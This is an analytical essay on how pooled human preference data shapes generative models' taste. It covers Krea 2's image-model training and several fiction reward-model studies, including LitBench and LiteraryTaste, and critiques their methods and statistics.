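The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Suppose the starting model produces the winner and the loser 10% of the time each. A tuned model that produces the winner 20% of the time and the loser 4% has the same loss as one that produces them 5% and 1% of the time, even though the second model produces the voters' favorite less often than the starting model did. Lee and colleagues found that training usually made both images less likely, which pulled the model away from what it had learned in pretraining and eventually left visible artifacts. They added a term to the loss to limit this drift, but they do not give its formula.

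The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a group of images for each prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Krea used four rewards:

| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| General aesthetics | Beauty, as learned from the preference data |
| Prompt following | The image against a checklist of requirements drawn from the prompt |
| Text rendering | Whether written words come out correctly |
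| Artifacts and structure | Extra fingers, malformed limbs and similar errors |

The artifact reward was necessary because training on beauty and prompt following alone produced images that looked fine at first glance but had the wrong number of fingers. Three of the four rewards have roughly checkable answers, which follows the distinction Krea drew in 2025 between taste and correctness. But the aesthetic reward is still a pooled reward model.

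### The prompt expander and its house style

People type short prompts, but Krea 2 was trained on long captions. A separate language model, the prompt expander, therefore rewrites a prompt like "a horse in a field" as a detailed description before it reaches the image model. The expander has to choose whatever the user left out, including the light, the medium and the mood, so much of the system's default taste depends on the expander.

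Lee and colleagues first trained the expander to recover detailed captions from shortened versions, which another language model had written to resemble what a user might type. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the expander for the quality of the finished image and for staying faithful to the request.

Under this training, an expander can learn a single safe style that reliably scores well and apply it to everything. To prevent this, the team added a reward for variety. They used DINOv3, a vision network that converts a picture into a list of numbers, to measure how much images made from the same prompt differed. They tried gradually reducing this reward during training, but once its weight became too small, the pictures quickly became less varied again, so they concluded that the reward had to stay on throughout.

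A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expander chooses between a house style and one alternative, and the house style scores g higher. Let the diversity reward be w times the chance that two images for the same prompt differ in style. If the expander picks the house style a share p of the time, that chance is 2p(1 − p), and the average reward, leaving out a constant, is

p·g + 2w·p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2 + g/(4w), or at p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The house style takes 75% of the images when w equals g, and all of them when w falls to half of g. The best p depends only on the current weight, so a large diversity reward early in training does not preserve variety if the weight is later reduced.

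The finding is plausible for that reason, but the only support for it is Krea's own account. Lee and colleagues describe the experiment as brief and publish neither the weights nor any measure of variety with and without the reward. Their reward also treats any visual difference as good, whether or not anyone wants the result. Variety helps when users can choose from it, as Krea users can with a batch of images, provided the batch contains something close to what they like.

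### Style references

Krea 2 also lets users supply one or more pictures and applies their style to a new subject. Users can set how strongly each picture counts, blend several, and choose how much the images in a batch should vary. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, a guide for programmers, gives a limit of ten reference pictures.

The hard part is separating style from content. Given a painting of a harbor as a style reference, the model should copy the brushwork without adding boats. Lee and colleagues name such content leakage as one of the most common failures. They say they solved it with a new self-supervised training technique (needing no human labels) followed by preference tuning. They do not explain the technique or report how often leakage still occurs.

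This form of steering suits people with minority tastes better than anything else in Krea's system, because the user supplies the example and no vote can overrule it. But the user has to know what they like and have a picture of it.

### One standard, or many to choose from

An opinionated model is risky for the public if it is the only one available. If a developer in the three-story example trained a generator to write only P, 45% of readers would always get their favorite story and 50% would always get their least favorite. On average, readers would do worse than with S, unless they find S so dull that getting their second choice is worth little to them. Minorities benefit when another developer offers Q and readers can find the model that suits them.

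Something like this supply exists for images. Krea publishes a raw version of Krea 2 for further training and offers add-ons, such as "neondrip" and "darkbrush", that each push the model toward one style. Outsiders make them too. In July 2026, the page for cocktailpeanut's *Krea 2 Identity Edit* listed 214 add-ons for the raw model. Some of these, including Identity Edit, are editing tools, so users have fewer than 214 tastes to choose from. Users also have to find the right add-on, and the people who build add-ons decide which tastes get one.

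In *A New Krea*, which announced a round of funding, Perez and Rodriguez promised that Krea's coming models would remove that search by learning each user's aesthetic preferences and improving with use. The Krea 2 report instead describes tools that users set by hand.

Krea has since published a technical report on Krea 3, a model for editing existing images that the company presents as fast and cost-efficient. *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the model launched on October 15 and that customers can train it on a particular product, person or style. Krea promotes it for changing only what the user asks, so the look of the result depends mostly on the original image. Krea 3 is therefore a weak test of whether one generator can keep many styles. Krea has also retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service, so people who liked that model's taste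 now have to download it and run it elsewhere.

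## Fiction judged by crowds, by literary experts and by general readers

Krea changed its generator's aesthetic mainly by changing who voted. The effect of choosing different judges is easier to see in fiction, because researchers have collected judgments of stories from Reddit users, business students, critics and graduates of writing programs. A consensus reader built from one group's judgments can rate stories quite differently from one built from another's.

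### From upvotes to pairs

One inexpensive source of votes is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers. Users post story ideas, others write stories in reply, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these upvotes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as the winner.

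Raw upvote totals are misleading, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs in which the totals differed by less than 25%. Stories posted earlier also have longer to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

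The filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule leveled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. Another, trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, reached 70% and usually picked the longer story. The best Bradley-Terry model trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general chatbots, scored 73% with no extra training, and small open models scored 56% to 60%.

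Fein and colleagues also tested the trained scorer against new readers' choices. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scorer picked the best and worst of each batch. When 46 online workers compared the two, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. That lead is small for a best-against-worst comparison, and only a little larger than the lead of S over P in the three-story example. It may be small because the scorer transferred poorly from Reddit stories to AI stories, because the stories were much alike, or because the workers wanted different things, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

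### What an upvote records

The researchers built each comparison afterwards from two stories' upvote totals, so an upvote was not a choice between the two, and the voter may never have seen the other story.

Which kind of story wins depends on how readers use their upvotes. Suppose everyone in the three-story example reads all the stories and upvotes only their favorite. P and Q each get upvotes from 45% of readers and S from 10%, so both polarizing stories beat the safe one. If readers instead upvote everything except the story they like least, S gets an upvote from every reader, while P and Q each get one from half of them. If the same readers voted directly on pairs of stories, S would always beat both P and Q.

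Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from LitBench and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor. One mixed dark themes with jokes that bordered on obscene, so the winners were not especially safe. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were confusing. A twist or a punchline probably does well on a forum where people read quickly, but the same readers may not want it in a novel.

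Fein and colleagues also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and say that the dataset reflects the consensus preferences of these groups. They add that people upvote partly for social reasons, such as altruism or a wish to express themselves.

### Two kinds of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modeled each reader separately. They wanted to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite. They combined five existing datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. Four of the datasets show how widely the results vary:

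| Readers | Texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 122 short film synopses, half by a small AI model | 57.6% |
| 10 creative-writing students | 65 stories about the same comic duel, 60 of them by AI | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | 180 synopses of imaginary films, by the writer Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | 48 stories, from *The New Yorker* or by AI | 2.2% |

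In the fifth dataset, 10 online workers rated 1,056 short stories.

Marco and colleagues described every text with 17 measurable features, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics, changes of mood, and how easily a language model could predict the words. For each reader, they took every pair of texts that the reader had rated differently. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the preferred text from the differences in features. The forest was more accurate than a weighted sum of the features, so a reader's response to one feature may depend on the others.

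The forests also showed how much each feature helped predict each reader's choices. This gave every reader a list of weights, and a clustering algorithm sorted the lists into two groups. The algorithm had no information about the readers' backgrounds, but most lay readers ended up in one group and most experts in the other. The writing students were split between them.

For the mostly lay group, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. The AI synopses that the business students tended to prefer had longer, more complex sentences but were still easy to read. For the mostly expert group, variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood were important. The human-written texts that experts preferred were less cheerful, covered a wider range of moods, and made larger jumps from one sentence to the next. Pron's synopses had an average mood score of 0.05, close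 to neutral, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4's.

These descriptions are less certain than the clusters because a forest's weights show that a feature mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction from the average features of the texts each group liked.

A more serious problem is that the lay readers and the experts judged different texts. Mood can't predict anyone's choices in a collection where every text has the same mood, so the algorithm may partly have grouped readers by the collection they read instead of by their taste. Two details count against this. The expert group included both readers of magazine stories and readers of film synopses, and the writing students were split even though their texts all came from one collection. But each student read only 13 texts, which is very few for fitting a model of someone's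 taste.

### How pooling treats the smaller group

Suppose every expert ranks the three stories P, S, Q, and every lay reader ranks them in the opposite order, Q, S, P. Excluding students, the five datasets contain 78 lay readers and 13 experts. If each of them votes once on each pair, Q beats S, S beats P, and Q beats P, each by 78 to 13.

In a Bradley-Terry fit, Q scores about 1.3 above S, and S about 1.3 above P. If the starting model writes the three stories equally often and β = 1, the tuned generator writes Q 74% of the time, S 20% and P 6%. With β = 0.1, it writes Q almost every time.

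The compromise won in the original example because the camps were the same size. When one camp is much larger, pooling produces that camp's favorite, which need not be bland, and the smaller camp gets its last choice. Q has the highest average value here, so a company that serves mostly lay readers might be content with it. If 78 experts and 13 lay readers had voted, the same procedure would have produced P. The result depends on how many people of each kind took part, though the developer may think of it as general literary quality.

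### A benchmark from trained raters

Another approach is to train raters to apply a common standard. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this for WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts range from poetry and fiction to advertisements and product manuals. Eleven raters trained for eight hours and then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish.

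The researchers wanted the texts in each pair to differ only in subjective quality. Software first discarded texts with serious errors. A pair then entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else obvious, such as a large difference in length, explained the preference.

Four standard reward models, which give each text a single number, picked the raters' choice only 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding averaged about 65%. The best of these three scored 81.8% on the English pairs, which is the paper's headline figure, and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs.

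The near-chance results are weaker evidence against reward models than they look. One of the four standard models, AceMath, was built to grade mathematics. Its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Ying and colleagues also tested no reward model trained on votes about fiction, like the ones that reached 78% on LitBench's own test.

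They argue that the models rely on crude rules for each genre, because a single model's accuracy could be below 25% in one genre and above 80% in another. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh and so seem to come from only about eleven pairs.

WritingPreferenceBench is a reasonable test of whether a model recognizes what a few trained raters consider creative. It can't show whether a model has learned one person's taste, because each pair has a single label that combines three raters' scores. The agreement rule also doesn't guarantee that readers in general would agree, because if each of three raters prefers one text or the other, at least two must agree. A pair that splits the public 55 to 45 can therefore be included, and its label will match the public majority only about 57% of the time.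 On such pairs, a model with perfect knowledge of the public's taste would score no higher than that, and a model that perfectly predicted a reader with unusual taste could do worse than chance. Testing for individual taste requires many votes from the same person, which LiteraryTaste provides for sixty readers.

### How much of taste fits into written criteria

Raters who follow a rubric can apply only the standards that someone managed to write down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of readers' taste such standards leave out. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, including fiction, humor, mathematics and software. The judgments come from upvotes, prizes, citations, editors' choices and similar decisions that people had already made.

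They divide shared preferences into three parts. The verifiable part covers what a computer program can check, such as how a story is divided into paragraphs. The articulable part covers what someone can describe in words for an AI judge to assess, such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud. The tacit part is anything else a model can learn from the texts and votes that the programs and written criteria don't cover.

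To measure the parts, Spangher and colleagues used automated methods to find as many useful programs and written criteria as they could. They trained one model to predict people's choices from the programs alone and another from the programs and the written criteria. A third, based on Llama 3.1, also learned from the full text. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the scores for four sets of judgments, followed by each part's share of the best model's improvement over guessing.

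| Judgments | Programs | Plus written criteria | Full model | Verifiable / articulable / tacit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% / 19% / 43% |
| Followers of serial novels on the site Royal Road | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 55% / 11% / 34% |
| Joke upvotes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 52% / 33% / 15% |
| Wigleaf Top 50, a yearly list of very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 70% / 30% / 0% |

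Written criteria therefore miss more than 40% of what the full model can predict about upvotes on the forum LitBench used. Preferences among jokes were surprisingly easy to explain. In software, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together covered at least 85% of the predictable preference. The Royal Road figure is less reliable because the AI judge performed poorly on those texts.

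Across fields, crowd votes were the hardest to put into words and experts' selections were the easiest. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment. The Wigleaf list fits this pattern, although no model predicted the guest editors' choices well.

The full model's lead could have come from something other than taste, such as the length or format of a post. When Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of 70 such variables, its score for story upvotes fell from 0.79 to about 0.74. If the score for written criteria stayed the same, the tacit share would drop to about 30%. They also tested whether one set of criteria fails because different kinds of story need different standards, but fitting separate criteria to each kind left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.126 compared with 0.124. But no expert in fiction wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might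 have found some that the automated search missed.

The missing part affects which stories a system favors. For one prompt about a necromancer, the model with written criteria chose from 22 candidates a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model chose a first-person account with no dialogue, and each model ranked the other's choice around tenth. Across 7,236 generated stories, the model with written criteria favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Marco and colleagues found that sentence rhythm mattered more to the mostly expert group, but the full model learned to favor rhythm from ordinary Reddit users, so lay and expert taste may differ less sharply than the two clusters suggest.

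Tacit taste still differs from personal taste, which Spangher and colleagues group with noise in a fourth term that they do not measure. A generator trained on their full model would learn more accurately what the consensus reader likes, but not how any one reader differs.

### Training on one author instead of many voters

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had experts and general readers judge the same texts. The datasets that Marco and colleagues combined did not have both groups' judgments of the same texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried producing distinctive fiction by training a model further without using readers' votes.

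The experts were 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each assignment specified the content and included a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

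The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into its author's passages. The researchers left the originals of the passages used in the test out of the training data.

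The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to the author's style. No expert judged their own work. The table shows the odds ratios, with the percentage of choices for the AI passage in brackets.

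| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Reading the odds ratios as ordinary odds exaggerates the effect. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 8.16 corresponds to readers choosing the AI passage about 74% of the time, whereas ordinary odds of 8 to 1 would mean 89%. The paper reports the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the formula.

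For the prompted models, experts chose the AI passage as better written 27% of the time, while general readers judging the same pairs chose it 57% of the time. A developer using the experts' votes would therefore tune a model toward the human passages, while one using the general readers' votes would tune it toward the AI passages. This supports the main finding of Marco and colleagues with a much better comparison, though these experts had also written the human passages and may have favored the habits of their own training.

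General readers also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes. Careless answers would also produce low agreement, and researchers could distinguish the two explanations only by having the same people judge the passages again. In either case, the 57% is an average that may describe few actual readers.

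After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. One reason is that fine-tuning removed the signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts had marked down prompted passages that looked machine-made, partly because of their clichés, and this penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 additional authors. But readers' judgments of quality improved for 24 of the 30 authors included in both conditions.

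Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author, ranging from $25 to $276. That price includes 100,000 words of raw text but not the human work of turning short passages into a book. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for the same amount of raw text. At the median price, thirty such models would cost about $2,400. Lambert put a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Results did not clearly depend on how much an author had written.

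The method avoids a compromise because each copy learns from one person's sentences. Popularity doesn't affect the training, so a copy can imitate an author most readers dislike as faithfully as a popular one. Krea's add-ons offer something similar for images. A developer could keep many small models and let readers choose among them, which would serve the admirers of P and of Q without deciding which group is larger.

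The experiment did not test whether an author's admirers would be satisfied with the imitations. Readers judged short passages whose content had already been supplied, and the researchers did not match them with authors they loved. A story in the right style can still have a plot that the reader finds tedious. Readers would also have to know which author they want, and that author must already have published enough to train on. Putting samples of the author's work in the prompt would be simpler than training. Experts disliked the results of that method here, but the models date from 2024 and current ones may do better.

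Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on an author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under US copyright law. If courts agree, developers will need the author's permission, and a license could cost far more than $81.

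## LiteraryTaste: sixty readers modeled one by one

A model trained on one author's books suits readers who can name an author they want more of. For other readers, a developer could try to learn each reader's taste from their choices. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried this with sixty people.

### A hundred choices per reader

Most of the researchers work at Midjourney, an image-generation company, and the others at four US universities. They hired the readers through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and paid each of them $100 for two to five hours' work. Each reader answered a survey about reading habits and tastes, then saw 100 pairs of 150-word passages and picked the one they preferred in each pair or answered "unsure". The survey recorded what readers say they like (stated preferences), and the pairs recorded what they choose when they see actual texts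 (revealed preferences). The survey came first so that the passages wouldn't change readers' ideas about their own taste.

The 6,000 choices cost about a dollar each, far less in total than the contracts Lambert described. Collecting this much data from each person would still be hard for a commercial product, since few customers would spend two hours choosing between passages before getting a story.

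The researchers cut the human passages at random from longer texts. Most came in roughly equal numbers from r/WritingPrompts, from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, and from Amazon previews of modern fiction. They added about 300 poems and 123 short stories that expert writers had revised in a workshop. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 wrote 600 passages. Of the 2,000 pairs, 1,400 contained two human passages and 600 contained a human passage and an AI one. In 400 of those 600, both passages were on the same topic.

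### How much the readers agreed

Three readers judged each pair. Chung and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P is how often two readers agree, and P_chance is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the groups of three. If readers rarely answered "unsure" and picked the first and second passages equally often, P_chance is 0.5, so two readers agreed on about 57% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, all three agreed on about 36% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

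Agreement depends heavily on which texts people compare, and experts agree more easily when one model is usually better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared stories by AI models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their agreement on overall preference was between about 0 and 0.07 on a similar scale. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three experts compared stories from a specially trained model with stories from a small baseline model, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of the story pairs.

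The sixty readers' survey answers also varied widely. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that also handles numbers and rankings), was 0.06 for favorite genres, 0.15 for reasons for reading and 0.18 for how important they considered qualities such as rich characters or surprising plots.

Low agreement could reflect different tastes or careless reading, as with the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But if a reader has a consistent taste, a model trained on some of that reader's choices should predict the rest better than a model of general taste does.

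### Predicting a reader's next choice

To compare several methods, the researchers trained on 90 pairs for each reader and tested on the other 10. They repeated this ten times so that every pair was tested once, which gave 600 test scores across the sixty readers.

The most powerful method used a separate reward model for each reader. Each model started as ModernBERT, an encoder (a network that processes text but doesn't generate it). The researchers then fine-tuned all of its weights with the Bradley-Terry loss.

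Logistic regression is much simpler. Two fixed networks turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with one network capturing meaning and the other style. The method then learned a weight for every number. Apart from small details, it is a Bradley-Terry model in which a passage's score is a weighted sum:

P(reader prefers A to B) = σ(w · (e(A) − e(B)))

Here e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings and w is the reader's list of weights. A two-layer neural network and a decision tree used the same embeddings.

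The remaining methods used general language models. In one version, the model was given five of the reader's earlier choices. In another, a language model turned all 90 earlier choices into a written taste profile, which OpenAI's o4-mini used to predict the reader's remaining choices.

For the pooled version, the researchers took the majority verdict of the three readers on each pair. They trained on about 1,800 of these verdicts at a time and tested on the other 200. They also asked o4-mini which passage people in general would prefer, without showing it any examples.

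| Method | Predicts | Accuracy | Checkpoint chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | One reader | 75.8% | Yes |
| Neural network on embeddings | One reader | 71.2% | Yes |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | One reader | 62.4% | No |
| Written taste profile | One reader | 61.4% | No |
| Language model with five examples | One reader | 55–56% | No |
| Decision tree on embeddings | One reader | 54.5% | No |
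| Fine-tuned encoder | Majority of three | 67.7% | Yes |
| o4-mini with no examples | Majority of three | About the same | No |

The main result is that personal encoders scored 75.8% and the pooled encoder scored 67.7%. Chung and colleagues conclude that group taste is harder to model than one person's taste, possibly because the three readers behind each verdict disagreed so much.

They also varied the number of training pairs. The personal encoders reached around 70% with 15 pairs, improved most between 15 and 30, and were still improving at 90. The written profile hardly improved with more pairs, perhaps partly because some of taste is tacit. Spangher and colleagues found that, for shared preferences, giving more weight to written criteria made a model lose some of that tacit taste.

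### The best of ten tries

The last column of the table matters because the two best personal methods also benefited most from a flaw in the test. The researchers trained each encoder for ten passes, or epochs, over its training pairs, tested it after each one, and reported the epoch with the best test score. They also chose among ten versions of the neural network by test score. Standard practice is to choose the epoch on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, but the study had no validation set. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found the same shortcut in most papers in another branch of machine learning.

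Choosing the best of several scores favors lucky ones, and luck matters much more on a test of 10 items than on one of 200. A model that guesses at random, with a 50% chance of being right on each item, has a 94.5% chance of getting at most 7 out of 10. The chance that ten independent tries all score 7 or less is 0.945 to the tenth power, or 57%, so at least one try scores 8 or more 43% of the time. The best of ten tries averages about 74% on 10 items, but only about 55% on 200.

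If each of the 600 test scores is the best of ten, as the paper's description suggests, averaging them doesn't remove this bias, even though it makes the result look precise.

The real inflation is smaller, because an encoder changes only partly from one epoch to the next, so its ten scores are not independent. But fewer than ten independent tries could account for the headline figure. If the personal encoders had a true accuracy of 62.4%, no better than logistic regression, the best of three independent tries would average about 75% on 10 items but only about 65% on 200.

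Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this kind of inflation by training 36,000 models, mostly small image and text classifiers. Choosing a model's settings on the test set instead of a validation set raised its test accuracy by about 0.1 points with 11,040 test items and by 1.3 to 2.8 points with 509. If the inflation grows in proportion to the random error in a test score, it would be roughly 9 to 20 points with 10 items and 2 to 4.5 points with 200. This extrapolation is crude because they compared 30 different settings instead of ten epochs of one run, but the difference between the estimates for 10 and 200 items is large enough to account for the whole gap of 8 points.

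They also found, somewhat reassuringly, that choosing on the test set hardly changed the ranking of the models. However, the models they ranked against each other all had test sets of the same size, whereas *LiteraryTaste* compares scores on 10 items with scores on 200.

The learning curve has the same problem. The encoders reached 70% with 15 pairs, but the best of ten independent tries at random guessing would average more than that, so the result is weak evidence that 15 choices are enough. The rise from 15 pairs to 90 is more believable, partly because logistic regression also improved with more pairs and involved no choice of epoch.

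### A safer comparison

The methods with no choice of epoch tell a different story. Logistic regression predicted individual readers' choices 62.4% of the time, while o4-mini, with no examples at all, predicted the majority's verdict about 68% of the time. On these figures, group taste is the easier one to predict. (Logistic regression also did poorly at predicting majority verdicts, worse than any of the language models.)

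Even this comparison is uneven, because a majority of three is a steadier target than one person. Given the readers' level of agreement, any one reader sides with the majority on about 79% of pairs. A model that matches the majority 67.7% of the time would therefore match a single reader about

0.677 × 0.785 + 0.323 × 0.215 ≈ 60%

of the time. The first term covers pairs where the model and the reader both side with the majority, and the second covers pairs where neither does. The figure would be somewhat higher if the model does best on pairs where all three readers agree.

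A fair estimate is therefore about 62% for a simple personal model and 60% or a little more for a model given no information about the reader. Personal models could still be useful despite this small difference, because logistic regression had to learn everything from 90 choices, including what nearly all readers like, while o4-mini started with a good approximation of general taste. A better design would start from general taste and learn only how each reader differs from it.

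Two studies of chatbots used such a starting point, and both found small gains from personalization. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. In blind conversations, these people preferred models tuned on the earlier ratings to an ordinary chatbot, but tuning to the individual was only marginally better than tuning to everyone's ratings together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the original ratings. A pooled model ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better pooled model added 1.11.

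Fiction may leave more room for personal taste than chatbot answers, which can be plainly right or wrong. Most people who gave those ratings had also held only about six conversations. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, such as in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to measure these differences reliably for any one person, and a hundred choices per reader is a better basis.

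The encoders may really have learned more than logistic regression did, since they can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses. The dataset is public, so anyone could check this by setting aside 10 of each reader's 90 training pairs to choose the epoch. Using the same epoch for all 600 runs would also remove nearly all the inflation.

### What the survey added

A survey takes much less time than a hundred comparisons, so it would help if stated preferences could replace some of the choices. The survey covered how often people read, why they read, which genres they enjoy and how much they value 12 qualities, including original style and skillful language. The researchers gave the models these answers along with demographic details such as education.

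Given only a reader's survey answers, o4-mini predicted that reader's choices 61.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.5% when given five of the reader's earlier choices instead, and 59.2% when given both. The survey worked as well as a written profile based on 90 choices, and adding the survey to that profile made no difference. But o4-mini was not tested on individual readers without any information about them. General taste alone should give about 60%, so the survey may have added very little.

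The survey worked best when a small network converted each reader's answers into adjustments to a shared logistic regression. This method reached 63.4% accuracy on readers whose choices it had never seen, about the same as logistic regression trained on 90 of a reader's own choices. Again, there was no version without the survey, so most of that accuracy may have come from the shared regression. A single encoder that received everyone's survey answers and choices reached only 54%, and only 55% on its own training pairs.

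Chung and colleagues suggest that the questions may have missed what matters, sixty people may be too few, or people's answers may conflict with their choices. Chen and colleagues found evidence for another explanation. People who said they valued a quality, such as creativity, gave higher ratings to chatbots that other people considered strong in it. But they did not consistently favor answers that scored higher on a simple automatic measure of that quality. So a reader who asks for "skillful and rich language" may really want it, but a model can still fail to identify which passage that reader will find skillful.

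More specific requests predicted preferences better in that study. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favored longer answers less in later ones. A fiction service might therefore learn more by asking readers whether they want less description or more dialogue than by asking how much they value style.

*LiteraryTaste* recommends training an encoder for each user, even with only 15 choices, and using a survey with a language model only when a developer lacks the computing resources for anything else. This advice relies on the inflated scores. Among the methods whose scores aren't inflated, the survey scored within a point of logistic regression trained on 90 choices.

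### Thirteen dimensions of taste

To describe how readers differed, the researchers used an AI tool called LLooM to find recurring features in the passages. After they merged similar ones, 13 remained. Six concern subject matter:

- family and relationships
- loss and grief
- conflict and survival
- social hierarchy and class
- identity and transformation
- memory and time

The other seven concern how a passage is written:

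- suspense and tension
- mixing of genres or realities
- characterization through dialogue
- genre conventions
- metaphor and personification
- repetition and fragments
- vivid sensory imagery

A language model rated every passage on each dimension. For each reader, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the differences in ratings between chosen and rejected passages. A positive weight means the reader tended to choose passages rated higher on that dimension.

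An algorithm sorted the readers into ten groups. The six largest contained 54 of the 60 readers, most of whom had fairly mild preferences. The six readers in the other four groups had stronger and more unusual tastes. One of them liked dialogue much more than any other group did. A pooled reward model would give that reader's votes almost no influence.

Some groups' choices matched their survey answers. All nine members of one group said they enjoyed crime fiction, mysteries or thrillers, and they tended to choose suspenseful passages. In other groups the connection was weak.

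The majority verdicts also showed some shared taste. On the whole, readers liked suspense, questions of identity and vivid imagery, and disliked repetition and fragments. Only six of the sixty preferred the human passages to the AI ones overall, which is consistent with how general readers judged prompted models in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The random cuts may have disadvantaged the human authors, since 150 words from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow.

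The researchers checked the dimensions by asking 21 other people to use a profile of the preferred features to identify the chosen passage in 70 pairs. The group's verdict was right 90% of the time. But each profile described how the chosen passage in that pair differed from the rejected one, so the check shows that the ratings describe the texts well, not that a reader's overall weights would predict the next choice.

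### What 150 words leave out

A passage of 150 words has no plot, pacing or ending, which may be what a reader cares about most. Someone who dislikes a page of quiet description may love the same page after two hundred pages of suspense. Chung and colleagues accept that their results don't cover story structure, and they haven't yet used the data to generate stories.

The pairs also differ from those a reward model has to judge in practice. Most combined unrelated texts, such as a Victorian novel and a Reddit story, so a personal model could do fairly well just by learning that a reader dislikes old-fashioned prose. A generator's versions of the same story usually differ much less. The 400 pairs on a shared topic are closer to this case, but each also compares a human text with an AI text.

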